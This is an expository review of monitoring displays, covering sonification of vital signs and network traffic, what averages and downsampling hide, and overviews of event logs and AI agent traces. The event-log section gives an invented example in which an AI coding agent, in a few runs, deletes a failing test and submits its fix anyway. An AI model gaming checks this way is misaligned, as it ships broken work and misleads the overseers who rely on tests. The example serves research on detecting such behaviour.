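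Switching between monitors makes saturation even harder to judge by ear. Riveros Perez and colleagues cite a comparison of 21 oximeters in which the pitch at 100% saturation ranged from 479 to 921 Hz, almost an octave. Using the same tones on every monitor would help, and so would giving each saturation range a distinctive sound. Paterson and colleagues added tremolo, a rapid wavering of the sound, and changed the sound's brightness so that listeners could recognize a range without remembering a pitch.

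### Listening to a patient's breathing

Watson and Sanderson (2004) designed a similar sound for breathing. A higher tone marked each breath in and a lower one each breath out. The pitch of both tones followed the carbon dioxide in the exhaled air, and their loudness followed the air flow, so a shallow breath sounded faint.

Watson and Sanderson compared monitoring by sound with monitoring by screen. Anaesthetists and people without that training monitored simulated patients while doing arithmetic, with a new problem every ten seconds. When the anaesthetists listened instead of using a screen, they remained highly accurate about the patient and did slightly better at the arithmetic. The others seemed to do better at one task only by doing worse at the other. Watson and Sanderson also found that some apparent differences between sounds came from how willing people were to report a change,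 not from how well they could hear it.

Ten seconds left plenty of time to check the screen, so researchers at the University of Queensland made the second task harder. They had 40 students with no clinical experience judge sums that appeared every 2.5 or 5 seconds, with the patient's screen behind them. Eight students used each of five displays: sound only, screen only, sound and screen together, and two mixtures in which they heard some vital signs and saw the rest. About once a minute, a voice asked about one of the vital signs.

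Students who could hear the breathing looked round much less than students who had to read the breathing values. None spent more than about 80 seconds of a ten-minute scenario looking at the patient's screen. But they were also less accurate about the patient, even when they had a full screen as well. Using the screen meant turning round, and they apparently relied on the sound instead. Students with sound alone answered fastest, and those with both sound and a full screen answered slowest, perhaps because they had to choose between what they had heard and what they had seen.

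People therefore sometimes relied on sound when looking at the screen would have given them a better answer. Two earlier experiments also found that people were less accurate with sound alone. One tested anaesthetists. The other tested untrained people, who did better at a steering task while monitoring by ear but noticed changes in the patient faster on a screen. In all of these tests, people answered questions about individual vital signs, which may put sound at a disadvantage. In a related experiment, people who had monitored by ear were much better able to talk about the patient's overall condition.

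One of the Queensland scenarios came from two real incidents in which distracted anaesthetists had not switched on the ventilator. In both, they realized the patient wasn't breathing as soon as the oximeter's pitch began to fall. In the simulation, the breathing sound faded into silence, and students who had been relying on it began to look at the screen more. They could not have identified the cause from silence alone, but it gave them a reason to turn round and check the screen.

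### Forest sounds for factories and networks

An alarm can also prompt someone to turn round, so a fair test of continuous sound should compare it with an alarm. Hildebrandt, Hermann and Rinderle-Ma (2016), in *Continuous Sonification Enhances Adequacy of Interactions in Peripheral Process Monitoring*, had 18 people do arithmetic while they looked after a simulated factory. Each person used a screen alone, a screen with alert sounds, and a screen with a continuous forest soundscape that followed events in the factory. Nobody had years of practice with the factory, because it was created for the experiment.

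People monitored the factory significantly better with the soundscape than with either other display. They solved an average of 125 arithmetic problems with the soundscape, 127 with the alerts and 131 with the screen alone, according to *Supplementary Material Part A* (2016). The differences in arithmetic were not significant, but with 18 people, a small drop in arithmetic performance could easily have gone unnoticed.

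The soundscape did not improve every measure of monitoring. With the soundscape, people refilled the factory's supplies when about 17% was left, compared with 25% with the screen alone. The sound therefore did not make them act earlier, and the difference could be due to chance. People serviced a machine only after it had stopped in 1 of 56 cases with the soundscape, 3 of 61 with alerts and 4 of 65 with the screen alone. These numbers are too small to show that the soundscape prevented breakdowns.

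*Sonification of network traffic flow for monitoring and situational awareness* (Debashi and Vickers, 2018) describes SoNSTAR, which also uses forest sounds and was built for people who guard computer networks. Ordinary traffic produces birdsong, while suspicious patterns produce the sound of rain, thunder, wind or a wolf. Debashi and Vickers compared SoNSTAR with Snort, a program that shows warnings as text. Ten postgraduate students with only general knowledge of network security used each program for seven minutes, and then both together. The researchers kept them talking throughout to divide their attention.

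| | Snort (text) | SoNSTAR (sound) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found | 31 of 31 | 33 of 33 | 30 of 30 |
| False alarms | 7 of 38 | 4 of 37 | 2 of 40 |

Everyone found every attack, so the test could not show whether sound improves the hit rate. The students had just heard all seven kinds of attack and had a sheet that described the sound of each. Almost half of the possible attacks on their answer sheets happened, which is far more than someone monitoring a network would normally face. The small difference in false alarms between text and sound could be due to chance. The students had fewer false alarms with both, but that condition always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

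Sound and text differed most clearly in how the work felt to students, who rated their frustration at 36% with sound and 71% with text, and the mental demand at 45% and 58%. Their confidence was almost the same, at 90% and 88%. Debashi and Vickers also cite a less encouraging experiment by Mancuso and colleagues, who turned the addresses on network messages into pairs of notes and each message's size into loudness. People did not detect attacks any better with these sounds. An attack may be hard to pick out when every message has a sound, whereas SoNSTAR gives suspicious patterns their own sounds.

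### Sleep recordings and heart attacks

People can feel that a sound helps them even when it doesn't improve their work. *EEG Sonification improves sleep staging performance in novice stagers* (Chin, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) tested sound for sleep staging, in which a person uses recordings of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity to decide which stage of sleep each 30-second stretch belongs to. Forty people with at least some experience classified 30 stretches from the screen alone and 30 with sound added, with no second task in either case. The sound was one of the brain signals, sped up to last 1.36 seconds.

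Sound made no significant difference to accuracy, speed or workload across the whole group, although 30 of the 40 people said it had helped and 39 said they would use a system that included it. The improvement mentioned in the title comes from an exploratory analysis of five experience levels. The 14 least experienced people, who had staged ten recordings or fewer in the past year, were more accurate with sound (p = 0.01). If sound had no effect, there would be about a 5% chance that at least one of the five groups reached p = 0.01. Novices may well benefit, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

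Sound made a much larger difference in a simulated emergency. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity from 12 angles, called leads. In one serious kind of heart attack, a normally flat part of the trace, the ST segment, rises in some leads. Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues (2025), in *ST Elevation Sonification of a 12-Lead ECG*, turned the height of the ST segment in each lead into a tone and asked 44 medical students to classify ECGs by ear alone. The students distinguished normal ECGs from heart attacks in all 660 trials. When choosing among five patterns, which differed in the location and severity of the attack, they were right 82% of the time. But the signals were clean and came from a simulator with a constant heart rate, so real patients' ECGs would be harder to classify.

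Tiesmeier, Tielking and colleagues then ran a randomized simulation with 32 of these students, reported in *Electrocardiogram sonification accelerates detection of ST elevation myocardial infarction* (2026). The students worked in pairs to treat a mannequin with chest pain. Its first ECG was normal, but 90 seconds later it developed a heart attack. Eight pairs had only the usual screen. The other eight also had the sound, but the researchers excluded one of these pairs because the sound failed. These are the median times for the remaining 15 pairs.

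| | Screen only | Screen and sound |
|---|---|---|
| First ECG to second ECG | 262 s | 118 s |
| Second ECG to diagnosis | 36 s | 10 s |
| First ECG to diagnosis | 302 s | 133 s |
| Start of exercise to aspirin | 460 s | 410 s |

After adjusting for the date of each session, Tiesmeier and colleagues estimated that sound brought the diagnosis forward by 163 seconds (95% confidence interval 74 to 252). Most of the gain came before the second ECG. The median time from the start of the heart attack to that ECG was 28 seconds with sound and 172 seconds without. The sound seems mainly to have alerted students that something had changed. A simple alarm might have done the same, but no group had one.

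Treatment sped up less than diagnosis did, with aspirin given only 50 seconds earlier. Every simulated patient had a heart attack, so the experiment measured speed but not false alarms. In an ambulance service where most patients with chest pain are not having this kind of heart attack, some crews might wrongly diagnose one from the sound. Experienced paramedics might also gain less than students, because they may be quicker to repeat an ECG without prompting.

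### Noise and annoyance

A loud sound can mask a quieter one, especially if they are close in pitch. Operating rooms are noisy with suction, conversation and other equipment, and anaesthetists get worse at telling saturation levels apart by ear as the noise increases. Turning up the oximeter makes its tone easier to hear but also more likely to mask speech or another alarm. The qualities of a single sound can also interfere with each other. For example, a change in loudness can make a tone seem to change pitch.

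This limits how many values a person can follow at once. The oximeter's tone conveys two and the breathing sound three, while a control room has dozens of readings. Designers can instead play the sounds in turn, but a nurse who heard a three-second earcon for each of ten patients would hear about any one patient only every 30 seconds. The nurse would be sampling the patients, much as people sample a panel of dials by looking at each in turn, and the time between samples would grow with the number of patients.

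Playing the sounds faster helps only up to a point. When Hermann, Grautoff and colleagues gave each of the 12 leads a drum beat and played the beats 40 milliseconds apart, the rhythm was too fast to make out, but a slower sequence often ran into the next heartbeat. For the simulation, they divided the leads into two groups of six tones and played each group once every eight heartbeats, or every six seconds at a heart rate of 80.

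A continuous sound also has to be bearable for a whole shift. In *Optimizing Aesthetics and Precision in Sonification for Peripheral Process-Monitoring*, Hermann, Hildebrandt and colleagues report that their first soundscape was effective but that people did not rate its sound highly. They designed a new version that gave up some function to be more suitable for long use. Tiesmeier and colleagues asked students, before the heart attack simulation, whether they could imagine listening to the ECG sounds for longer. The answers were middling, with medians of 3 and 3.5 out of 5 in the two groups.

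A pleasant sound may not be the most effective one. Among the pairs with sound, those who found it less pleasant were quicker to make the diagnosis after the second ECG. Seven pairs are too few to draw a conclusion, but it is plausible that people would miss an easily ignored sound when they need to notice it.

People who dislike a sound can turn it off, as many operators already do with alarms they no longer trust. SoNSTAR has a volume control for each kind of event, so a user who mutes the thunder won't hear the warning of the attack that triggers it. If a breathing sound stops, the patient may have stopped breathing or a loudspeaker may have failed. The sound did fail for one pair in the heart attack simulation. A faint background tone that plays whenever the system is working would let listeners tell the difference.

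### What a mapping discards

The ECG sound sorts the height of the ST segment into five steps, so rises of 0.11 and 0.19 millivolts produce the same pitch, though the larger one fades a little more slowly. SoNSTAR plays thunder when a computer receives between 300 and 1,000 connection requests and answers few of them, so an attack could triple in size without changing the sound. It also plays similar events only once, which keeps the forest sounds from becoming a roar but hides how many events occurred.

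Some mappings from data to sound add variation that means nothing. In *Rapidly Learned Identification of Epileptic Seizures from Sonified EEG*, Loui, Koplin-Green and colleagues (2014) turned brain recordings into music. They kept every twentieth data point, rounded it to the nearest note of a five-note scale, and varied the loudness at random. Listeners without medical training could not tell seizures from normal activity at first, but did better than chance after a short training session. Because the loudness was random, a listener who took a loud note as a sign of trouble would have been misled. The study did not compare listening with reading the same recordings on a screen.

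Sound leaves no record, even when it conveys every value. Someone who has just walked in can see the last hour on a trend line, but she can't hear the beeps she missed. Sound is therefore most useful as a prompt to look at a nearby screen that shows the value, its history and the other readings she needs to find the cause.

### Minutes of testing, years of use

The students in the SoNSTAR experiment listened for seven minutes at a time, and the heart attack simulation lasted at most 13 minutes. The Queensland students completed eight scenarios of about ten minutes each, with breaks. These sessions are too short to show whether people stop noticing a sound after a month, or whether the sound helps an operator whose attention drifts late in a quiet shift. Events were also frequent, so listeners had little time to get bored.

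The pulse oximeter is the main exception, since anaesthetists have worked with its tone for decades. Riveros Perez and colleagues note that deaths related to anaesthesia fell significantly in developed countries as the device spread. But the oximeter also added an alarm and an on-screen number, and other parts of anaesthesia changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the fall in deaths how much the tone contributed. To find out whether a continuous sound helps in a control room, researchers would have to leave it on for months, compare it with an alarm that uses the same data, and record how often operators turn it down.

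## What do averages, sampling and thresholds remove?

Most monitoring systems compress their data before displaying it or turning it into sound. A trend chart may plot one average a minute, a database may keep every tenth reading, and an alarm log records only the moments when a value crosses a limit. These steps can't add information about a fault, and each hides different faults. Even so, people in one large experiment located faults more accurately on averaged charts than on raw ones, because viewers can't use all the information in a jagged line.

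### The data processing inequality

Let F be the condition of the plant (faulty or not), D the recorded data, and S what the screen shows. If a computer produces S from D alone, then

I(F; S) ≤ I(F; D)

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no display computed from the data can contain more information about the fault than the data does. The display that stays blank below 90 °C, for example, shows no sign of the stuck valve at 83 °C, although the temperature record does. The same limit applies to trained models. A model can detect a fault that a person would have overlooked, but only if its input contained some trace of the fault.

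The two sides are equal when S is a sufficient statistic, a summary that loses nothing relevant to one stated question. Suppose a fault can only shift the average temperature by a fixed amount, and the readings scatter independently around that average in a bell curve of known width. The mean of the readings is then sufficient for detecting the fault, so an operator who has it gains nothing from the individual values. But the mean is nearly useless for telling whether the temperature ever passed 95 °C, which requires only the maximum.

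The data processing inequality assumes that nothing enters the process except the data. *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?* (2015) points out that people break this condition when they interact with a display, because they bring in outside knowledge. For example, an operator who remembers that a contractor worked on the outlet pipe that morning can pull up the pipe's readings, which an automatic summary would have no basis for selecting.

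*Visual Abstraction* (2019) measures the total information lost as the entropy of the data minus the entropy of the images, where entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify one possibility among many. A reading with 1,024 equally likely values takes 10 bits. A light with three colours can convey at most 1.6 bits, so at least 8.4 are lost. But this measure counts every lost bit equally, whether or not it relates to a fault. Since any useful display of a large record loses something, *A Short Introduction to Information-Theoretic Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021) argues that designers have to decide what to lose and how.

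### Four faults in one signal

Suppose a sensor takes one reading a second. The readings average 50 with a standard deviation of 1, and an alarm sounds above 60. Four things can go wrong:

- The signal jumps by 100 for two seconds.
- The average drifts upwards by 0.1 a minute, reaching 56 after an hour.
- The standard deviation doubles to 2, while the average stays at 50.
- Two sensors that normally swing between 47 and 53 together, once every 15 seconds, fall out of step, so that one rises as the other falls.

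The table shows which of these faults an operator could still see if the system kept only one kind of summary for each minute. In normal operation, the mean is 50, the maximum about 52.3 and the 95th percentile about 51.6. The drift values are from the end of the hour.

| Kept for each minute | Two-second jump | Slow drift | Wider scatter | Sensors out of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Faintly (53.3) | Yes (56) | Hardly (50) | No |
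| Maximum | Yes (150) | Yes (58.3) | Yes (54.6) | No |
| 95th percentile | No (51.9) | Yes (57.6) | Yes (53.1) | No |
| Every tenth reading | One time in five | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Count of crossings above 60 | Yes (1) | Not within the hour | No (0) | No |

The mean for the minute with the jump is (58 × 50 + 2 × 150) ÷ 60 = 53.3, which is well below the alarm limit and the same as for a minute spent entirely at 53.3. A statistical rule could still catch the jump, because the one-minute means of this signal normally vary by only about 0.13, but an operator looking at a scale from 0 to 100 probably would not. Averaged over an hour, the jump raises the mean to 50.06.

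The percentile excludes the highest 5% of readings, or three a minute, so a two-second jump barely affects it. A four-second jump would raise it to 150. The maximum shows three of the four faults but doesn't distinguish them well, since a maximum of 54.6 could mean wider scatter or a drift of 2.3. The mean distinguishes these two cases. The maximum also would not show a sudden drop, so the system needs a minimum as well.

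Keeping every tenth reading is the only one of these summaries that reliably shows the two sensors out of step, if the system samples both at the same moment. But it distorts their rhythm: by the sampling theorem, a 15-second cycle needs a reading at least every 7.5 seconds, and with one every ten seconds it looks like a 30-second cycle. The other summaries miss the fault because they treat each sensor separately, and neither sensor has done anything unusual by itself. An ecological interface can show this fault by drawing the relation between the two.

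No single method in the table catches all four faults, but a system that kept each minute's maximum and every tenth reading would leave a trace of them all. It would store 7 numbers a minute instead of 60.

Averages also show changes late. On the night the cooling valve stuck, a chart of the average over the previous ten minutes would have shown 83 °C five minutes after the reactor reached it, leaving the operator 19 minutes before the safety limit instead of 24.

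### Equal summaries of unlike data

Adding more statistics to an average can still leave the shape of the data hidden. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe published four sets of 11 points with the same means, standard deviations and correlation. One set forms a loose sloping line when plotted, another a curve, another a straight line with one stray point, and the last a vertical stack with one point far from it.

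Anscombe didn't explain how he had made his four data sets, which have nearly the same summary statistics but look different when plotted. *Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) describes a program that produces such sets. It moves a few points slightly at random, favours moves that bring them closer to a chosen shape, and rejects any result that changes the summary statistics at the second decimal place. In 200,000 rounds, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, it turned a shapeless cloud of 182 points into recognizable figures. It also turned the "Datasaurus", a set of points that looks like a dinosaur, into other pictures with the same statistics.

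Statistics that resist outliers can also hide differences in data. Matejka and Fitzmaurice created different data sets with the same medians and interquartile ranges. They also made six quite different distributions that produce an identical box plot, a chart designed to show spread. Their data sets are artificial, so they show that different data can share a summary, but not that this happens often in a plant.

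Totals can mislead even when every number is right. In Simpson's paradox, a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Matejka and Fitzmaurice built a data set with a strong positive correlation overall (+0.81) and a negative one within every group. The table gives the number of faulty batches in an invented factory with two production lines, to show how the paradox could fool someone monitoring it.

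| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Old line | 90 of 900 (10%) | 36 of 300 (12%) |
| New line | 2 of 100 (2%) | 21 of 700 (3%) |
| Both lines | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) | 57 of 1,000 (5.7%) |

Both lines got worse, but the overall fault rate fell by more than a third because the factory moved most of its work to the better line. A manager estimating how many faulty batches customers will receive can use the overall rate, but an engineer checking whether the machines are wearing out needs the rate for each line. If her screen showed only the overall rate, she would be wrongly reassured.

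### Downsampling that keeps the extremes

Some compression is unavoidable when a chart has to show more readings than the screen has pixels. *M4* (Jugel, Jerzak and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an engineer who opens the last 12 hours of data from a machine sensor that takes 100 readings a second, which is 4.32 million readings. On a chart 1,000 pixels wide, each column of pixels has to represent 4,320 readings, or about 43 seconds of data.

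Plotting the average for each pixel column flattens the peaks. Min-max downsampling keeps the lowest and highest readings in each column instead, so a two-second jump still shows. It still draws some pixels wrongly, because the line between two columns should run from the last reading in one to the first reading in the next, and min-max may have discarded both. M4 keeps the first and last readings in each column as well as the lowest and highest.

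Jugel and colleagues prove that the first, last, lowest and highest readings in each pixel column are enough to draw exactly the same black-and-white line as the full data. Within a column the line has no gaps, so its lowest and highest points determine which pixels are black. Only one line segment crosses from each column to the next, and it runs from the last reading in one to the first reading in the other. A chart 1,000 pixels wide therefore needs at most 4,000 points, however long the record. Slides from the University of Washington's *CSE442 Scalability* show a million readings drawn with 2,653 points.

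*Data Point Selection for Line Chart Visualization* (2023) found that M4 is no longer exact when software softens the edges of a line with shades of grey, as common charting tools do by default. M4 also needs the exact width of the chart, which changes whenever someone resizes the window. The same study compared M4 with min-max, with taking every *n*th reading, and with LTTB, which picks the reading in each stretch that forms the largest triangle with its neighbours. For a given small number of points, min-max and LTTB usually came closest to the chart of all the readings, and every *n*th reading was the worst. LTTB sometimes dropped the highest or lowest reading in the whole record, which is a serious flaw in a monitoring chart. Min-max charts also changed least when the user scrolled or zoomed. *MinMaxLTTB* (2023) describes a faster hybrid that selects extremes and then applies LTTB to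 them. These comparisons measured differences between images, not how well people found faults using them.

Even a perfect M4 chart only reproduces the line chart drawn from all the data, so it hides whatever that chart hides. One jump and twenty jumps within the 43 seconds covered by a pixel column can produce the same vertical stroke. The two sensors that fall out of step complete almost three swings in each column, so each appears as a solid band from 47 to 53 both before and after the fault. A small drift is also hard to see in a band that already fills much of the chart.

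### What people see in averaged charts

*ASAP* (Rong and Bailis, 2017) presents a method for charts in which short fluctuations obscure a longer change. In one example, the daily rise and fall in the number of New York taxi passengers hides a week-long dip at Thanksgiving. Averaging over a week reveals the dip, but averaging over a month hides it again.

The software automatically chooses the averaging period that makes the line as smooth as possible without reducing its kurtosis, a measure of how much of the variation comes from rare, extreme values. If the record is calm apart from one sharp spike, any averaging would lower the kurtosis, so the software does not smooth the data. It should therefore preserve the two-second jump that a fixed one-minute average almost erases.

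Rong and Bailis tested the method with 700 online workers and five records with known anomalies. The workers read a description of the anomaly and chose which fifth of the chart contained it. Those who saw the smoothed charts were 21.3% more accurate and 23.9% faster than those who saw the raw data, and on average 26.7% more accurate than those who saw charts designed to reproduce the original shape, such as M4. In a separate test, 20 graduate students chose the smoothed chart as the best of four in 65% of cases.

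This result is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits an ideal reader who extracts everything from the data. A person glancing at thousands of jagged points extracts much less. Averaging removed information the workers weren't using and made the rest easier to see. But the workers knew that an anomaly was present and what it looked like, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a person who ignored the chart would have been right one time in five. Most of the anomalies also lasted a long time, which favours smoothing. In the English temperature record, the anomaly was a warming trend over decades, and Rong and Bailis's own method did worse than an average so long that they had included it as a bad example.

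When people aren't told what to look for, the chart affects what they notice. In *The Effect of Smoothing on the Interpretation of Time Series Data*, Stein, Jacobson and Chevalier (2023) showed 999 people charts of COVID-19 case counts with daily bars, a line averaging the previous seven days, or both. People reported a repeating pattern more often when the bars were visible (by 23 percentage points) and an upward or downward trend more often when the line was visible (by 9 points).

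Much of the repeating pattern came from offices that reported few cases at weekends, so a seven-day average usefully removed it. In a plant, a repeating pattern may be the fault itself, such as a pump that surges every 15 seconds, and an average over a whole number of cycles removes that too. Stein and colleagues had no right answers to score against, so their experiment shows that people saw different things in the two charts, but not whether either chart made them more accurate. The line could also create an impression, as it did on one chart where cases rose throughout. People who saw only the bars expected the rise to continue, while many who also saw the line took a kink at its end for a peak.

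### Showing what a summary leaves out

A designer can draw the average as a line and shade the range between the lowest and highest readings behind it. For the invented signal, this takes three numbers a minute and shows the jump, the drift and the wider scatter. Rong and Bailis also suggest laying their smoothed line over an M4 chart of the original data. For sensors that should move together, the designer can add the largest difference between them in each minute, which would rise from 0 to about 6 when they stopped moving together.

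The display should also show how much it leaves out. "53.3, mean of 60 readings, highest 150" takes little more space than "53.3" and gives the operator a reason to look further. The count matters because sensors sometimes fail at the moment of a fault. If the two readings at 150 went missing, the mean would be 50 and the maximum would look normal, but the label "58 of 60 readings" would show that two were missing.

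Clicking on a minute should then open its 60 readings, so that the operator can investigate a question the designer hadn't planned for. This only works if the system has kept the readings. Once a database has replaced them with averages, no later software can recover what the averages lost, a consequence of the data processing inequality. Keeping every reading from a slow sensor takes little storage. At 60 bytes a reading, the size Jugel and colleagues use in their example, one reading a second adds up to about 1.9 gigabytes a year. At 100 readings a second, each sensor produces 189 gigabytes a year. A plant with thousands of these sensors may have to keep the full record for only a few weeks, and after that keep just the extremes, regular samples and the minutes around each alarm.

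## Can an overview of a large event log show where to look?

An event log, the time-ordered record of what a system or its users did, consists mostly of named actions such as "open file" or "run test". These actions can't be averaged, so designers compress logs by drawing the order of events and merging similar records. In one small study, a clearer layout helped people answer set questions about an AI agent's log faster and probably more accurately. None of the studies below measured whether an overview helps people notice a fault they weren't asked about, and the usual ways of simplifying a log tend to remove the rare records that may show such a fault.

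### Overview first or search first

Shneiderman (1996), in *The Eyes Have It*, gave designers a much-repeated rule: overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand. A reviewer starts with a picture of the whole collection, enlarges the part that interests her, removes what doesn't matter, and clicks on single items to read them. Shneiderman based the rule on his design experience, not on an experiment. He printed it ten times in a row, once for each project in which he had rediscovered it, and called it only a starting point.

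He also described a common design in which the user moves a box over the overview and a second window enlarges whatever is inside the box by 3 to 30 times. A log of 40,000 lines fills 800 screens of 50 lines each, which exceeds that range, so a reviewer would need at least one more view in between.

Shneiderman distinguished looking for a known item from browsing for unexpected patterns. A map is good for browsing, but someone who knows a city's name but not its location may do better with an alphabetical list. In *Search, Show Context, Expand on Demand* (2009), van Ham and Perer argued that many people who work with large networks of data are looking for a known item. A fraud analyst wants to know which accounts are connected to one suspicious account, and the overall shape of the banking system doesn't help her. A drawing of the whole network may also be so cluttered that she can't follow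 a single line.

They proposed that the analyst should search for an item, see its surroundings, and expand the picture from there. Their program decides what to show by giving each item a score:

interest = general importance + match with the search + closeness to the chosen item

The program starts with the chosen item and repeatedly adds the neighbour with the highest score until the picture reaches a set size. Important items also raise the scores of their neighbours, so the program can reach them through unimportant ones.

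Van Ham and Perer tried this on more than 300,000 US court decisions linked by 3.3 million citations. They searched for religion and discrimination, then chose a case from 1980. The picture included a leading Supreme Court decision on discrimination that didn't contain the search words and had no direct link to the chosen case. Drawing every case within two citations of the chosen case would have put 2,345 cases on the screen. Neither researcher was a legal expert, and they describe their examples as anecdotal.

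Starting with a search works well when a complaint or an alarm has already pointed to one record. Without one, the reviewer doesn't know what to search for. Van Ham and Perer's score can also hide things because it favours cases that many others cite. A log viewer that favoured common events in the same way would leave out rare ones, although a designer could reverse the score. Abello, Hadlak and colleagues (2013), in *A Modular Degree-of-Interest Specification for the Visual Analysis of Large Dynamic Networks*, adapted the score to networks that change over time, where viewers can easily miss a small change.

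### A thousand runs in one picture

An invented example shows what an overview can leave out. A company has an AI agent fix software bugs overnight. Each run starts when the agent reads a bug report and normally ends when it submits a fix. One morning the log contains 1,000 runs.

| Path | Runs |
|---|---|
| Read, edit, test, submit | 620 |
| Read, edit, test, edit, test, submit | 270 |
| Read, test, edit, test, submit | 80 |
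| Read, ask for help | 18 |
| Read, edit, test, delete test, test, submit | 3 |
| Nine other paths, which split off right after "read" | 9 |

In three of 1,000 runs, the agent's fix failed a test, and the agent deleted the test and submitted the fix anyway. The reviewer doesn't know this yet and has no time to read all the runs.

One way to condense the log is to merge runs that begin with the same events into a tree. According to the University of Maryland, the program in its *LifeFlow* project does this and draws each branch as a coloured bar whose height is proportional to the number of records. The gap between two bars shows the average time between the events. Here all 1,000 runs share the bar for "read", and 893 of them continue with "edit" and "test". After that test, 620 runs go on to "submit", 270 to "edit" and 3 to "delete test". On a screen 1,000 pixels high, the "delete test"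 bar would be 3 pixels high. With a million runs in the log, each pixel would represent 1,000 of them, and a branch with three runs would not show.

Real logs have far more paths than this one, so designers often hide the ones that few runs take. Suppose the display leaves out every path taken by fewer than 1% of runs, which here means fewer than ten. The four remaining paths cover 988 of the 1,000 runs, so the display looks tidy and nearly complete, but it no longer shows any of the three faulty runs.

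The 12 hidden runs are also the best ones to read, because a quarter of them are faulty, compared with 0.3% of the whole log. The reviewer would find all three faults by reading those 12, whereas 12 runs picked at random would have about a 1 in 28 chance of containing any.

She could find the gap by comparing the 893 runs that enter the first test in the tree with the 620 + 270 = 890 that leave it. Like the water balance check in the leaking tank, this is easy to overlook. The display can do the subtraction for her and draw a thin, clickable branch labelled "3 other runs", which takes little space.

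### Flow diagrams, clusters and shared events

A flow diagram needs less space than a tree because it merges runs whenever they reach the same event, even if they came by different routes. But the three runs that split off at "delete test" rejoin the others at the next test. The diagram then shows 973 runs going from "test" to "submit", and the reviewer can't tell which of them passed through the deletion.

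Clustering groups similar runs and shows a typical member of each group. A program can measure how different two runs are by counting the changes needed to turn one into the other. Each faulty run differs from the 270 runs in the second row by a single step, "delete test" instead of "edit", so clustering will probably put it in their group and show only a normal run.

Minimum description length is a more principled way to choose what to show. The program looks for a few patterns, plus corrections to them, that together describe the log as briefly as possible. In a simple version,

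total cost = events in the patterns + corrections to individual runs

The pattern in the second row already matches the faulty runs except for one event in each, so the program needs only three corrections to describe them. A separate pattern would need six entries, one for each of its events. The program chooses the shorter description and files the runs under the second pattern. With seven such runs, a separate pattern would be shorter, and the deletions would appear in the overview. In this version, seven runs are enough whether the log contains 1,000 runs or a million, while a 1% threshold would need 10,000 in the larger log. The corrections also preserve what happened, so a designer could list the runs that needed one.

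Aligning the runs on a shared event removes nothing from the runs that contain it. The display shifts each run sideways until the chosen event is in the same column. If the reviewer aligns the log on "submit" and looks two columns to the left, she sees "edit" in 970 runs and "delete test" in three, leaving aside the nine odd ones. But the 18 runs that ended in a request for help have no submission to align, so she has to look at them separately. She also has to choose the right event, because the deletions would be much harder to pick out if she aligned the runs on "read".

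All of these methods depend on the event names in the log, and a programmer who chooses those names is already compressing the data before anyone draws an overview. If the software recorded the deletion of a test as "edit", the three faulty runs would look identical to the 270 normal ones in any tree, cluster or pattern. The reviewer would have to open the runs to see which files the agent had changed.

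### Testing the summaries

Designers have mostly evaluated these methods by showing them to experts. Zinat, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Visual Summarization Techniques for Event Sequences*, reviewed 14 papers that introduced new methods and found that 13 relied on case studies. They then ran what they believe was the first controlled comparison, with 180 participants and six datasets, including hospital visits, a basketball match and the careers of university professors.

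One study compared three methods for summarizing event sequences. CoreFlow builds a tree. It takes the highest-ranked event, for example the most frequent one, and separates the sequences that contain it from those that don't. It then cuts off everything before that event and repeats the process on what remains. SentenTree extracts common patterns in a similar way but draws them as a flow diagram. Sequence Synopsis uses minimum description length. Each participant read three true statements about one set of data and rated, from 1 to 7, how well each method's picture matched the statements.

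| Method | Average rating | Typical time per picture |
|---|---|---|
| CoreFlow (tree) | 2.95 | 31 s |
| SentenTree (flow diagram) | 3.35 | 34 s |
| Sequence Synopsis (description length) | 3.86 | 46 s |

The times were converted from the logarithms that Zinat and colleagues report. The method with the best ratings also took the longest to read. Even its average rating was slightly below the middle of the scale, so people often found that the picture didn't clearly show something true about the data.

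Participants' comments suggest why. The most common complaint was that key events were missing. CoreFlow accounted for 46.5% of these complaints, SentenTree for 38.2% and Sequence Synopsis for 15.2%. CoreFlow and SentenTree left out events that appeared in too few sequences, with the cut-off set between 5% and 30%. Sequence Synopsis has no such cut-off and can give a less common event its own pattern.

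These ratings can't be turned into a hit rate, because they measure people's opinions of a picture, and the researchers supplied the statements, so nobody had to discover anything. The "anomalies" were also common. One was that only about half of 215 injured children had their treatment steps in the right order, and another concerned 8 of 40 professors. An overview that clearly shows an anomaly affecting a fifth of the records may still hide one affecting three in 1,000.

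### AgentGUI

A trace is the event log of one AI agent's run, with its actions, the results of the tools it used and its stated reasoning. People find raw traces hard to read, so developers have built viewers for them. For example, *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that helps developers and researchers view, annotate and demonstrate what an agent does. Two newer viewers come with user studies.

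*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that shows each agent as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office. Clicking on a desk opens the agent's trace in several forms, including a timeline of how long each activity took and a feed that separates reasoning from tool requests and their results. The reviewer can also open the agent's files and terminal, and interrupt the agent with new instructions.

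Eight people each answered questions about two traces, viewing one in AgentGUI and the other in the agent's standard dashboard. Both programs contained the same kinds of information. The 14 or 15 questions on each trace were about, for example, what the agent had done, which files it had produced and how long each part had taken.

| | Dashboard | AgentGUI |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 145 s | 90 s |
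| Correct answers | 80% | 93% |

At these rates, a person would give about 20 correct answers an hour with the dashboard and 37 with AgentGUI. The differences in time (p = 0.023) and accuracy (p = 0.031) were both statistically significant. AgentGUI saved people the most time on questions about output files (74 seconds) and about how long things took (59 seconds). For questions about how long things took, the reported p-value of 0.008 is the smallest this test can give with eight people, so all eight were faster with AgentGUI.

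The gain in accuracy is less certain, because one person scored only 50% with the dashboard. Without that score, the dashboard's average would be about 84%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, but it measured speed and accuracy separately and found no sign that people had traded one for the other. Participants also reported less effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

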